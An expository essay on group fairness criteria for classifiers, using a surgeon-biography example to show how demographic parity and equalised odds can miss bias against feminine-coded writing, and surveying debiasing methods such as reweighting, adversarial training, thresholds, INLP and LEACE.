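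Demographic parity is a poor fit for predicting somebody's current job, because nurses, for instance, are mostly women. Hardt and colleagues object more generally that it rules out perfect predictions whenever the true outcome is correlated with the protected attribute. It also permits a firm to accept qualified men and unqualified women, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. They note that this can happen without malice if the firm has little data about women and so chooses badly among them.

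A perfect predictor always satisfies equalised odds. The criterion suits decisions where mistakes do harm and the predictions can be checked against what happened. Hardt and colleagues also like that it gives companies a reason to collect better data about people outside the majority, since a model that works well only for the majority fails the test. But the criterion is only as good as the record of true outcomes. A job title is a fairly reliable record, but a hospital's past hiring decisions may reflect the discrimination that an auditor is looking for.

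Choosing between the criteria is therefore partly a moral decision about which inequalities are acceptable, as Baumann (2025) emphasises in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*.

### When the criteria conflict

Let $p_w$ and $p_m$ be the shares of women and men who really are surgeons, known as base rates. Suppose that a classifier satisfies equalised odds, with a true positive rate $t$ and a false positive rate $f$ in both groups. It then accepts a share $p_w t + (1-p_w)f$ of the women and $p_m t + (1-p_m)f$ of the men. The difference is

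$$(p_w - p_m)(t - f)$$

Demographic parity requires this to be zero, so either the base rates must be equal or $t$ must equal $f$. If $t = f$, the classifier is useless because it accepts surgeons no more often than other people.

Bargh and colleagues prove this result and illustrate it with an invented bank that uses a classifier to choose mortgage applications for full review. Of 2,000 applicants new to the workforce, 200 (10%) would repay on time, as would 2,000 (33%) of the 6,000 experienced workers. The table shows three possible classifiers, with the percentage for new workers first and experienced workers second.

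| Classifier | True positive rate | False positive rate | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No better than chance | 30 / 30 | 30 / 30 | 30 / 30 |
| Satisfies equalised odds | 70 / 70 | 30 / 30 | 34 / 43 |
| Satisfies demographic parity | 70 / 70 | 26 / 10 | 30 / 30 |

Only the useless classifier satisfies both criteria. To select equal shares of the two groups, the last classifier selects 26% of the new workers who would not repay on time, compared with 10% of the experienced workers who would not.

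Hardt and colleagues estimated what the criteria would cost a lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and race as the protected attribute. A single threshold for everybody earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, but it made loans much harder to get for black people who would have repaid than for others who would have repaid. Equal opportunity earned 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Demographic parity made loans easier to get for black people who would have repaid than for white people who would have repaid. These percentages depend on the lender's assumed costs.

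*Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), which covers automated machine learning in human resources, reports that optimising a model for demographic parity often makes it perform worse on equalised odds.

### What the criteria take for granted

Anyone who applies either criterion to gender makes three assumptions.

Demographic parity and equalised odds both assume that everybody has a known gender label. Random mistakes in the labels shrink the measured gap. If women and men are equally numerous and a share $e$ of each group has the wrong label, the measured gap is $(1-2e)$ times the real one, so with one label in ten wrong, a gap of 10 points looks like 8. Mistakes that are not random can do more damage. If the classifier treats mislabelled people worst, the auditor may count their bad treatment towards the wrong group.

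Another assumption is that the labels cover everybody. If the only labels are "she" and "he", people whose biographies use "they" are left out of both groups' rates, so a classifier could misclassify all of them without affecting either criterion.

The third assumption is that differences within a group have no bearing on fairness. A woman whom the classifier fails to identify as a surgeon might complain that it treats men better than women, that it treats other women better than her, or that it is wrong because she is a surgeon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes complaints that involve a comparison with other people from those that do not, such as the third. Group fairness criteria address only the comparison between women and men.

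### The argument

Cheng and colleagues object that group fairness treats a group as if possessing some characteristic were all there was to belonging to it. Their objection rests on an argument with four premises:

1. The criteria depend only on the decision, the true outcome and the gender label.
2. Gendered language varies among people with the same label.
3. Decisions can follow that variation while the rates for women and men stay equal.
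4. Some decisions that follow it are unfair because of gender.

So satisfying the criteria does not establish that a classifier treats people fairly with respect to gender.

The first premise is true by definition, but it has strong consequences. Swapping the decisions for a female surgeon whom the classifier accepts and one whom it rejects leaves every rate in the formulas unchanged. If the classifier must accept 80 of 100 female surgeons, there are about $5 \times 10^{20}$ ways to choose the 80, and all of them give the same rates. One way is to accept the 80 whose biographies sound most like men's.

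The study of Twitter users by Bamman and colleagues supports the second premise, although Twitter may be a poor guide to how surgeons write. The third premise is only a claim that something can happen, so simple arithmetic is enough to establish it. Whether real classifiers behave this way is an empirical question.

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise, but how it connects to the third also matters. Someone might agree that favouring masculine writing is unfair, but only because it leaves women as a group worse off than men. On that view, the unfairness disappears once the rates are equal, and the argument fails. The argument works only if a woman can still have a complaint about gender when women on average do as well as men. The case for this depends on why rewarding conformity to gender norms is wrong.

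### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has to pick out the surgeons among 200 women and 200 men. Each group contains 100 surgeons. In each group, the classifier accepts 80 of the surgeons and mistakenly accepts 10 of the 100 other people.

In each occupation category, half of the women have masculine-coded biographies, whose text is close to what people expect of men, and half have feminine-coded ones.

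| Group | Surgeons accepted | Others accepted | Surgeons missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 20% |
| All women | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 20% |
| Women with masculine-coded biographies | 48 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 4% |
| Women with feminine-coded biographies | 32 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 36% |

Demographic parity holds because the classifier accepts 90 of the 200 women and 90 of the 200 men, or 45% of each group. Equalised odds also holds, because both groups have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. Yet the classifier is nine times as likely to miss a female surgeon with a feminine-coded biography as one with a masculine-coded biography.

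Chance is unlikely to explain this split. If style made no difference and the classifier missed 20 female surgeons at random, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tries.

The base rates are equal here, so the problem does not come from the conflict between the two criteria. Baumann describes a third standard family of criteria, sufficiency, which requires a decision to be equally trustworthy for each group. Sufficiency also holds here, so adding it would not expose the problem. In each group, 80 of the 90 people whom the classifier accepts are surgeons, and 90 of the 110 whom it rejects are not.

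Among the accepted women, 32 of the 34 with feminine-coded biographies are surgeons (94%), compared with 48 of the 56 with masculine-coded ones (86%). One would expect this difference if feminine-coded biographies needed stronger evidence of surgery to be accepted, although other explanations are possible.

How bad can the hidden difference get? Let $q$ be the share of female surgeons with masculine-coded biographies, and let $t_m$ and $t_f$ be the true positive rates for masculine-coded and feminine-coded biographies. The overall rate for women is the weighted average

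$$t = q\,t_m + (1-q)\,t_f$$

and equalised odds constrains only this average. With $t = 0.8$ and $q = 0.5$, the rate for feminine-coded biographies could be as low as 60%. If only a fifth of female surgeons had feminine-coded biographies, the classifier could miss every one of them and still find 80% of female surgeons overall. A very accurate classifier leaves much less room: with $t = 0.98$ and an even split, it must find at least 96% of the surgeons in each half.

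Checking equalised odds at more thresholds does not solve this problem. Hardt and colleagues also define equalised odds for scores, which requires female and male surgeons to have the same distribution of scores, and likewise women and men who are not surgeons. A score that meets this definition satisfies equalised odds at every threshold. But the distributions for female and male surgeons can match perfectly even if the lowest-scoring women are mostly those with feminine-coded biographies.

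### When a preference for masculine writing does show up

Group fairness criteria miss the preference for masculine writing in this example, but they often detect such a preference because it usually affects the averages.

Say that a classifier finds 96% of surgeons with masculine-coded biographies and 64% of those with feminine-coded ones, whether they are women or men. Half of the women and a fifth of the men have feminine-coded biographies. The true positive rates are then

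$$0.5 \times 96 + 0.5 \times 64 = 80\% \quad \text{for women}, \qquad 0.8 \times 96 + 0.2 \times 64 = 89.6\% \quad \text{for men}$$

and the gap of 9.6 points violates both equal opportunity and equalised odds.

The rates would be equal only if women and men wrote in feminine-coded ways equally often, or if something else offset the classifier's higher scores for masculine writing. Women and men are unlikely to write this way equally often if "feminine-coded" means typical of women's biographies. An offset is more plausible, since a developer who sees the gap might lower the threshold for women until it closes. The classifier would then pass the test but still score masculine writing higher.

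Equal rates are some evidence against a strong preference for masculine writing when nobody has adjusted the classifier. If the developer adjusted it to equalise the rates, they are evidence of little beyond that adjustment.

### What Hardt and colleagues say about ignoring the features

Hardt and colleagues, who introduced equalised odds, knew that it leaves out the content of a text. They call a criterion "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint distribution of the true outcome, the protected attribute and the decision or score, as both equalised odds and demographic parity do. They see this partly as an advantage, because companies often keep their formulas and training data secret, and because judging individual features requires either subjective interpretation or assumptions about causes.

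They also use two imaginary lenders to prove that it has a limitation. One lender's score combines an applicant's financial activity with the language spoken at home. The language reveals the applicant's protected group but has no other connection with repayment, so this lender seems to be profiling people. The other lender's score uses only income, which seems far less objectionable because income directly affects whether people can repay, although it also differs between the groups.

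Yet the scores can be statistically identical. In the proof, the protected attribute $A$ and the outcome $Y$ each take the values $1$ and $-1$. The two groups are the same size, and the probability that $Y = y$ in group $a$ is $1/(1+e^{-2ay})$. Financial activity equals $Y$ plus random noise from a standard normal distribution, and the profiling lender's best score is

$$R = A + Y + \text{noise}$$

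For the other lender, Hardt and colleagues choose the distribution of income $X$ within each group to match that of $R$. They also set the probability of outcome $y$ at income $x$ to $1/(1+e^{-2yx})$, so the outcome depends on $X$ exactly as it depends on $R$ in the first case. The outcome, the group and the score then have the same joint distribution for both lenders, so every oblivious test must give the same result for both, and both fail equalised odds.

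Although this proof concerns differences between groups and the surgeon example concerns differences within one, both problems arise because the auditor sees only labels, outcomes and scores. These don't show whether a low surgeon score came from the word "mother" or from a lack of surgical vocabulary.

Hardt and colleagues show that the two lenders remain indistinguishable, even to someone who has all the features, unless that person knows what the features mean or makes assumptions about causes. Similarly, even with access to the text, any test for a preference for masculine writing needs a judgement about which words are relevant to the job.

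### Necessary but not sufficient?

Defenders of demographic parity and equalised odds can reply that the criteria were only meant as necessary conditions for fairness, and the record largely supports this. Hardt and colleagues write that satisfying equalised odds "should not be considered a conclusive proof of fairness", and that violating it does not prove unfairness either. They recommend using it to find problems that deserve a closer look.

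Dwork and colleagues had been even blunter about statistical parity five years earlier. They gave three examples in which parity holds but the outcome is "blatantly unfair":

- A company looks for talented people by selecting those who studied economics. In one group the most talented go into finance, while in the other they go into science and engineering. The company picks equal shares of both groups but gets the wrong people from the second.
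- An employer deliberately invites unqualified members of a minority to interviews, so that their failure will justify rejecting the minority in future.
- An advertiser shows a product to equal shares of two groups, but picks people in one group who are likely to want it and people in the other who are not.

Dwork and colleagues call the last case "subset targeting". It is possible because parity for a group does not imply parity for its subsets. The surgeon example applies this principle to the way women write. The logic was therefore already known when Cheng and colleagues made the argument in 2021. They added a particular subset and the claim that unequal treatment of this subset is a matter of gender.

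The reply accepts the argument's conclusion. That conclusion would be harmless if everyone who used the criteria treated them as a first check, but in practice people are less careful. Bargh and colleagues report that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights' framework for assessing profiling directly recommends statistical parity and does not explicitly mention error rates. An agency that relied only on this framework would be treating one criterion as sufficient.

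Brian Hedden has questioned whether most of the fairness criteria are necessary for probability estimates to be fair. *People are not coins* (2022) defends the criteria by arguing that his doubt does not extend to most automated decision systems, which can harm the people they misclassify. In those cases, fairness may require at least one of the criteria.

A more modest view seems right to me: the criteria provide evidence.

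Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, defends a similar position on a related measure, the ratio of false positives to false negatives. She argues that a difference in this ratio between two groups is not itself unfair but is a reason to suspect unfairness. In the surgeon example, the ratio is 10 to 20 for both women and men, which raises no suspicion. But it is 8 to 2 for women with masculine-coded biographies and 2 to 18 for women with feminine-coded ones. The classifier's errors mostly favour the first group and mostly disadvantage the second, which on Hellman's view is a reason to investigate.

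### Adding more groups

A different objection is that the fault lies with the labels and not with the criteria. Nothing in the formulas limits them to "she" and "he". Hardt and colleagues state that the protected attribute can take values "in any space", including continuous ones. Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, give a version of equalised odds for any number of groups $s$ and any number of classes, such as occupations:

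$$P(\hat{Y}=k \mid Y=c,\, A=s) = P(\hat{Y}=k \mid Y=c)$$

Equalised odds requires that, among people whose true occupation is $c$, the probability of predicting occupation $k$ is the same for every group, for all $c$ and $k$. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) similarly extends demographic parity to multiple classes, using the example of a bank that must offer each of three loan tiers to the same proportion of every group.

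This objection is mathematically correct. If an auditor of the surgeon classifier treated "woman, masculine-coded" and "woman, feminine-coded" as separate groups, equalised odds would fail, with rates of 96% and 64%. The argument is therefore about the criteria as people usually apply them.

An auditor could add the right groups and still miss the problem by pooling them again. Bian and You describe several ways to extend demographic parity beyond two groups. One pools all the disadvantaged groups and compares them with the privileged group. In the surgeon example, with men as the privileged group, this compares 45% with 45% and finds no difference. Another compares each disadvantaged group with the privileged one and averages the sizes of the differences. The classifier accepts 56% of masculine-coded women and 34% of feminine-coded women, each 11 points from the men's 45%, so the average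 is 11 points.

Conditional demographic parity would not reliably find it either. This version compares only people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as women and men with the same credit score. An auditor who matched people by writing style would compare women and men whose writing is feminine-coded. If the classifier treated both groups equally badly, it would meet the criterion.

Practitioners also still usually compare only two groups. According to Bian and You's catalogue, most of the familiar group measures were originally defined for a single attribute with two values. The software package described in *Fairmetrics* (2025) evaluates group fairness for only two groups, partly because researchers have not agreed on how to handle more.

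Small samples also make these rates hard to estimate. With 50 feminine-coded female surgeons, a measured true positive rate of 64% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. With 10, it would be about 30 points. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) points out that $n$ two-valued attributes produce $2^n$ groups, so group sizes shrink quickly as attributes are added. A style label further splits groups that may already be small.

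Style labels are also harder to assign than pronouns are to count. Labelling a biography "feminine-coded" requires a measure of gendered language and a cut-off, and biographies just above and below the cut-off will be almost identical in style. More categories would reduce the difference between neighbouring ones, but leave even fewer people in each.

### Why single out gendered language?

Women differ in many other ways, and no classifier can treat every possible subgroup equally. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) raises this problem for combinations of demographic categories. A survey with 6 options for religion, 7 for race, 20 for country of origin and 3 for sexual orientation would already produce 2,520 combinations, and it is unclear where to stop.

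A worse problem than the number of combinations is that any classifier that makes mistakes is wrong about everyone in some subgroup, namely the people it misclassifies. In the surgeon example, the 20 women whom the classifier missed form a subgroup with a true positive rate of zero. Finding a subgroup with a bad rate therefore proves nothing unless there was a reason to care about that subgroup before looking at the errors.

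Gendered language matters because of its connection with gender. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, explains that discussions of discrimination often return to gender and race because many societies have organised themselves around these characteristics. As a result, gender and race limit people's access to work, education, credit and housing all at once. By contrast, an employer who dislikes semicolons may treat some applicants badly, but those applicants are unlikely to face the same problem when they apply for a loan.

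Cheng and colleagues argue that gendered language falls on the gender side of this distinction. They cite research showing that letters of recommendation describe women as more communal and less assertive than men, which disadvantages the women described that way. If employers already penalise women for seeming feminine, a classifier that does the same adds to that pattern.

This answer gives a reason to examine gendered language before examining semicolons, but it leaves unclear how to treat a feminine-coded word that also signals a specialism, such as "children" in the biography of a surgeon who operates on them.

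## What the standard interventions change

A developer whose classifier fails demographic parity or equalised odds can change the training data, change how the classifier learns from it, remove gender from the numbers that represent the text, or change the classifier's decisions. Most of these methods use the gender label to find and shrink differences between "she" and "he" biographies. Whether they also affect differences among women depends on the method.

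| Intervention | What the gender label determines | Needed for each new biography? |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | How much a training biography counts | No |
| Separate classifiers | Which classifier scores the biography | Yes |
| Reductions | What each mistake costs during training | No |
| Name penalty | Nothing, because names replace it | No |
| Adversarial training | What a second model tries to guess | Not necessarily |
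| Group-specific thresholds | The score a person needs | Yes |

The last column matters legally because anti-discrimination law limits the use of protected attributes in employment, even for reducing bias (Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2019, *What's in a Name?*). A method that uses these attributes only in training, or not at all, may be easier to defend.

### Reweighting the training data

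Cheng and colleagues reweighted the Bias in Bios dataset so that women and men count equally within each occupation. If an occupation has $n_w$ "she" biographies and $n_m$ "he" biographies, the weights of a "she" biography and a "he" biography are

$$\alpha_{\text{she}} = \min\left(1, \frac{n_m}{n_w}\right), \qquad \alpha_{\text{he}} = \min\left(1, \frac{n_w}{n_m}\right)$$

Among 1,000 surgeons, of whom 146 are women, each woman's biography has a weight of 1 and each man's has a weight of 146/854, or about 0.17. Both groups then have a total weight of 146. (Surgeons as a whole now count for 292 instead of 1,000, so a lopsided occupation has less influence on training than a balanced one of the same size.)

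Suppose the word "mother" appears in 20% of women's biographies and 5% of men's, whatever their occupation. If women are 14.6% of surgeons and 91% of nurses, the word appears in about 7% of surgeons' biographies and 19% of nurses', so a classifier will learn to treat it as evidence against being a surgeon. Reweighting the data so that women and men count equally within each occupation brings the figure to 12.5% for both, and the word is no longer evidence of either occupation.

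Now suppose only 10% of female surgeons use the word, compared with 20% of female nurses. After reweighting, it appears in 7.5% of surgeons' biographies and 12.5% of nurses', so the classifier can still lower a woman's surgeon score for mentioning that she is a mother. Reweighting removes the link between the gender label and occupation, but not a link between writing style and occupation among women, because all the women in an occupation have the same weight.

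The standard interventions may not even close the gap between groups. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) tested an older reweighting method on data about income, reoffending, bar exams and occupational prestige, and found that it often left substantial disparities.

### Training a separate classifier for each group

Another option is to train one classifier on women's biographies and another on men's, and to use the gender label to choose between them. The women's classifier has no men in its training data, so it cannot penalise a word merely because women use it more than men do. But it can still pick up differences among women. In the example above, it would learn that "mother" is twice as common among female nurses as among female surgeons.

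Cheng and colleagues looked for gendered words that influence such classifiers in the six occupations with the most uneven numbers of women and men. They present "girls", "women", "gender", "romance", "daughter" and "sister", among others, as mattering more to separate classifiers than to a single classifier with group-specific thresholds. However, a word only needed a weight more than 0.7 times its weight in the other classifier to be listed, and "mother" met this rule in both directions. The lists are good evidence that gendered words still influence both kinds of classifier, but weak evidence about which kind relies on them more.

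Splitting the data also leaves each classifier fewer examples to learn from. Agarwal and colleagues describe a 2018 version by Dwork and others in which transfer learning lets the classifiers learn jointly from the separate sets. There is no classifier for people whose biographies use "they", so Cheng and colleagues had to run both classifiers when studying such biographies.

### Changing the cost of mistakes

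The reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues trains ordinary classifiers but changes what their mistakes cost. Normally every mistake costs 1. The method adds an amount $\delta$ to the cost of answering "yes", and for equalised odds this amount depends only on the person's gender label and true label. For surgeons, the adjustments for women and men have to balance:

$$p_w\,\delta_w + p_m\,\delta_m = 0$$

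where $p_w$ and $p_m$ are the shares of the data made up of female surgeons and male surgeons. With 146 women and 854 men, a discount of 0.5 for accepting each woman requires a surcharge of about 0.09 for accepting each man. Rejecting a female surgeon is then 1.5 more expensive than accepting her, while for a male surgeon the difference is only 0.91.

The algorithm trains a classifier, measures how far it departs from the criterion, changes the penalties on its predictions to counteract the departure, and trains again. After many rounds, it returns a mixture of all the classifiers, which uses one at random for each decision. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data and enough rounds, the mixture comes close to the lowest error that any mixture can achieve while satisfying the criterion. In their tests, the algorithm generally matched or beat the alternatives.

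Every female surgeon gets the same discount, whatever her biography contains. The classifier can identify more of them by accepting those it narrowly rejected before, or by giving less weight to the word "mother", which would help different women. The discount favours neither method, so which one the classifier uses depends on the data.

Cheng and colleagues used the method only with word embeddings. It was too computationally demanding to run with BERT, an early language model from Google, and it failed to narrow the gap with the bag of words.

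### Using names instead of gender labels

Romanov and colleagues wanted a method that works when gender labels are missing or illegal to use, so they used people's names, which most datasets of biographies contain. For each person $i$, they averaged the word embeddings of the first and last names to get a list of numbers $n_i$. These embeddings contain some information about gender and ethnicity. When the researchers sorted the names in Bias in Bios into 12 clusters, two contained mostly women's names, one mostly men's names and another mostly Asian names.

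They then added a penalty to the usual measure of error, $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \bigl\| \operatorname{Cov}_{c}(p_i, n_i) \bigr\|$$

Here $C$ is the set of occupations, $p_i$ is the predicted probability of the person's true occupation, $\operatorname{Cov}_c$ is the covariance among people in occupation $c$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If surgeons with names like Emily tend to get lower surgeon scores than those with names like James, the covariance is not zero, and training pushes the classifier to reduce the difference. A second version of the penalty compares the average probabilities of clusters of names. In both versions the names affect only the training, and the classifier never receives them as input.

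The gain in fairness on the biographies was small, and the classifier lost hardly any accuracy. The root-mean-square gap in true positive rates fell from 0.173 to between 0.165 and 0.169, depending on the version and its strength. With names and pronouns deleted, the gap started at 0.111 and ended between 0.107 and 0.112.

Overfitting seems to be a large part of the explanation. The classifier had more than 11,000 words to work with, and at the stronger setting the gap was only 0.05 on the biographies it had trained on. On a simpler dataset about incomes, for which Romanov and colleagues had to invent the names, the covariance penalty cut the gap from 0.299 to 0.163. In the biography classifier, "she" and "her" had counted heavily against being a surgeon, and the penalty did reduce their weight somewhat.

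The penalty does not account for differences in score between women who share a name. Two surgeons called Emily Clark have the same name embedding, so if one writes about her children and the other about her awards, the penalty depends only on the sum of their scores. But names reflect age and ethnicity as well as gender, so the penalty can reduce some differences among women that a penalty based on a "she" label would not.

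### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training adds a second model, the adversary, which is trained to guess the gender label from the classifier's output. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) train both models together. The classifier is trained to predict the occupation while making the adversary's guesses worse. For demographic parity, the adversary receives only the classifier's prediction. For equalised odds, it also receives the true occupation, so it can succeed only by finding information about gender beyond what the occupation reveals.

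Let $g_P$ be the change to the classifier's weights that would increase its own error fastest, and $g_A$ the change to the same weights that would increase the adversary's error fastest. Each training step moves the weights in the direction opposite to

$$g_P - \frac{g_P \cdot g_A}{\|g_A\|^2}\, g_A - \alpha\, g_A$$

The first term improves the occupation predictions. The middle term cancels any part of that improvement that would help the adversary, and the last term worsens the adversary's predictions, with a strength of $\alpha$.

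Zhang and colleagues prove that equalised odds holds if the best possible adversary can predict gender no better from the prediction and the true occupation together than from the true occupation alone. It is less certain that training reaches this point, because their proof about where training ends up assumes conditions that, as they concede, most neural networks do not meet. On census income data, they came within about one percentage point of equalised odds.

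Their simplest example shows how a classifier can pass such a test without changing how it ranks people within a group. The data are simulated. Each person has a group label $r$, which is 0 or 1, and a measurement $u$, which tends to be higher in group 1. The classifier adds these up and converts the sum into a probability:

$$0.7u + 0.7r \quad \text{before}, \qquad 0.6u - 0.6r + 0.6 \quad \text{after adversarial training for demographic parity}$$

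The classifier now subtracts 0.6 from everyone in group 1, which offsets their higher measurements, while the weight of $u$ has hardly changed. Everyone in a group has the same $r$, so the order within each group depends only on $u$, before and after the intervention. If $u$ were a measure of masculine writing, the women with the most masculine writing would still rank highest among women.

A classifier that does not receive the gender label can make this adjustment only by changing the weights of words, which can change the order among women. But the method does not require the new order to favour masculine writing less. The adversary receives only the scores, the true occupations and the labels "she" and "he". Once female and male surgeons have the same distribution of scores, it can no longer use the scores to predict a surgeon's gender, whatever the order among the women.

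More recent methods have the same limitation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, sort penalties of this kind into three families: those that match predictions across groups, those that match internal representations across groups, and those that reduce the statistical dependence between predictions and the protected attribute. Their own penalty compares the whole distribution of predictions instead of just the averages. It produced better results on four tabular datasets and one image dataset, but it still compares one labelled group with another.

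### Group-specific thresholds

Hardt and colleagues proposed adjusting the decisions after training, so a company can keep its existing classifier and use different thresholds for women and men.

Suppose the classifier scores five women surgeons' biographies at 0.9, 0.7, 0.55, 0.4 and 0.3, from the most masculine-coded to the most feminine-coded. With a threshold of 0.6, it recognises two of the five women (40%) and 60% of male surgeons. Lowering the women's threshold to 0.5 raises their rate to 60%, so equal opportunity holds.

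The woman who gains scored 0.55 and has the next most masculine-coded biography of the five. The order of the women is unchanged, and the classifier still misses the two with the most feminine-coded biographies. No threshold can recognise either of them without also recognising every woman who scored higher. Recognising the lowest-scoring of the five would require a threshold below 0.3, where the classifier would probably also accept many women who are not surgeons.

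Equalised odds is harder to satisfy because the false positive rates have to match too. A threshold of 0.5 may also accept women who score between 0.5 and 0.6 but are not surgeons. If no pair of thresholds equalises both rates at a useful level, Hardt and colleagues randomise, for example by drawing lots to decide which of two thresholds applies to a particular woman. Even then, a woman with a lower score never has a better chance than one with a higher score.

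For systems that output only a "yes" or "no", *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) describes how to give each person a final "yes" with a probability that depends only on the original decision and the group. In the example, the system could keep the two women it already recognises and give each of the other three a one-in-three chance. The average rate is again 60%, and the most feminine-coded woman now has the same chance as the one who scored 0.55. But women who are not surgeons and originally got a "no" also have a one-in-three chance of a "yes", and the two most masculine-coded surgeons are still certain to be recognised.

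Hardt and colleagues call all such decisions "derived", meaning that they depend only on the original output, the group and chance. A derived decision makes no further use of the text, so it cannot identify and correct a score that is too low because of the word "mother". Thresholds also preserve the order of scores within each group, as Cheng and colleagues point out, so any association among women between scores and gender norms remains unchanged.

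Adjusting decision thresholds after training reduced disparities to levels statistically indistinguishable from zero in tests by Agarwal and colleagues, though it sometimes produced more mistakes than the reductions method. It is also easy to apply because the model doesn't need retraining. LinkedIn, whose service affects more than 600 million users, has adjusted its rankings after training to make its recommended candidates representative of the wider pool.

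### Removing the gender direction from word embeddings

The remaining methods change the numbers that represent the text. They could do more to affect differences among women, because they act on how gendered a text is and not just on the gender label of the person it describes.

In a word embedding, subtracting the numbers for "she" from those for "he" gives a direction, which researchers treat as running from feminine to masculine. A word's position along this direction serves as a measure of its gender bias. Bolukbasi and others proposed what is now called hard debiasing in 2016. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, describe how it works. The method derives a gender direction $g$ of length 1 from ten pairs such as "he" and "she", and removes each word's component along it:

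$$v' = v - (v \cdot g)\,g$$

Hard debiasing of word embeddings keeps the gender in words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "queen". It makes every neutral word equally close to both members of each gendered pair, so that "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he".

Gonen and Goldberg showed that a lot of information about gender survives debiasing. They took the 500 most masculine and 500 most feminine words by the original measure, excluding those that are gendered by definition, and had an algorithm sort the debiased versions into two clusters. The clusters matched the original division for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. It identified the original gender association with 88.9% accuracy after debiasing, down from 98.3%. With a method designed to confine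 gender to a single number during training, the classifier's accuracy was higher, at 96.5%.

The reason is that hard debiasing barely changes how similar neutral words are to one another. For two words $v_1$ and $v_2$, the usual measure of similarity becomes

$$v_1' \cdot v_2' = v_1 \cdot v_2 - (v_1 \cdot g)(v_2 \cdot g)$$

If two words each have a gender component of 0.2, removing it lowers their similarity by only 0.04. "Nurse" therefore stays close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", although it has moved away from "she".

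Gonen and Goldberg tested the most gendered words in the vocabulary. Their results would probably be weaker for ordinary words, but the most gendered words are also the most likely to affect a biography's score. The researchers worry that a résumé classifier could learn to penalise one stereotypically feminine word and then extend the penalty to similar words. This concerns them more than links to "he" and "she". Hard debiasing leaves those similarities between words in place, and guarantees only that neutral words have no component along one chosen direction.

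### Removing every direction that predicts gender

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let the data determine which directions to remove. Their method, iterative null-space projection, works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to guess the gender label. It gives each text or word $x$ the score $w \cdot x$, where $w$ is a list of weights.
2. Remove the component of every $x$ along $w$, so that this classifier's score becomes zero for everything.
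3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until no linear classifier beats guessing the more common label.

A linear classifier could still identify the gender association of 80.7% of words after the removal of ten directions that people had picked by hand, but only 54.4% after the removal of ten found in this way. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%, no better than chance.

A small neural network still recovered the gender association with 85.0% accuracy. The method does not protect against this because the network can combine features in ways that a linear classifier cannot. Another non-linear classifier did no better than chance, so how much gender information appears to remain depends on which classifier is used to test for it.

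Ravfogel and colleagues also applied the method to Bias in Bios, with names and pronouns left in. The gap in the table is again the root-mean-square gap in true positive rates.

| Representation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
| Word embeddings | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| BERT | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |

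These reductions are much larger than those from the name penalty, although accuracy fell by about five points with the embeddings and BERT. With the embeddings, the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.896 to 0.425. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' study, deleting names and pronouns had lowered it only to 0.71.

Ravfogel and colleagues believe the learned directions capture subtle signs of gender that people would not think of. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) casts doubt on this. A single projection, which removed the difference between the average woman and the average man, hid the label from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of projection did. The further effects of the extra rounds came mainly from discarding dimensions, not from removing subtler gender bias.

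### LEACE and the limits of erasure

*LEACE* (2023) put this on a firmer footing. The name is short for "least-squares concept erasure", and the method rests on a theorem: no linear predictor can use a text's features to predict the gender label if and only if the average features of women and men are equal. To "predict" here means to achieve a lower error, on any of the usual (convex) measures, than giving everybody the same prediction. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the features as little as possible:

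$$r(x) = x - M^{+} P M\,(x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the texts. The matrix $M$ rescales the features so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ picks out the direction associated with the label, and $M^{+}$ undoes the rescaling.

LEACE does affect differences among women. It removes the component that a least-squares regression would use to predict "she" or "he". After the removal, that regression gives every biography the same score, even those of two women it had placed far apart, which no choice of threshold could achieve.

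The effect on occupation classification was less durable. On BERT representations of the biographies, LEACE reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But refitting the occupation classifier to the altered representations raised the gap to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement. Linear predictors still could not recover the gender label, so the refitted classifier must have relied on other features that work better for one gender than for the other.

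Equal average scores for women and men do not guarantee demographic parity. If three women score 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7 and three men score 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9, both averages are 0.5, but a threshold of 0.6 accepts two of the women and only one of the men.

Gender can also remain detectable within an occupation. Ravfogel and colleagues anticipated this problem, so in each round of their biography experiments they trained the gender classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen occupation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that methods like LEACE cannot avoid the problem when the label and the task are associated.

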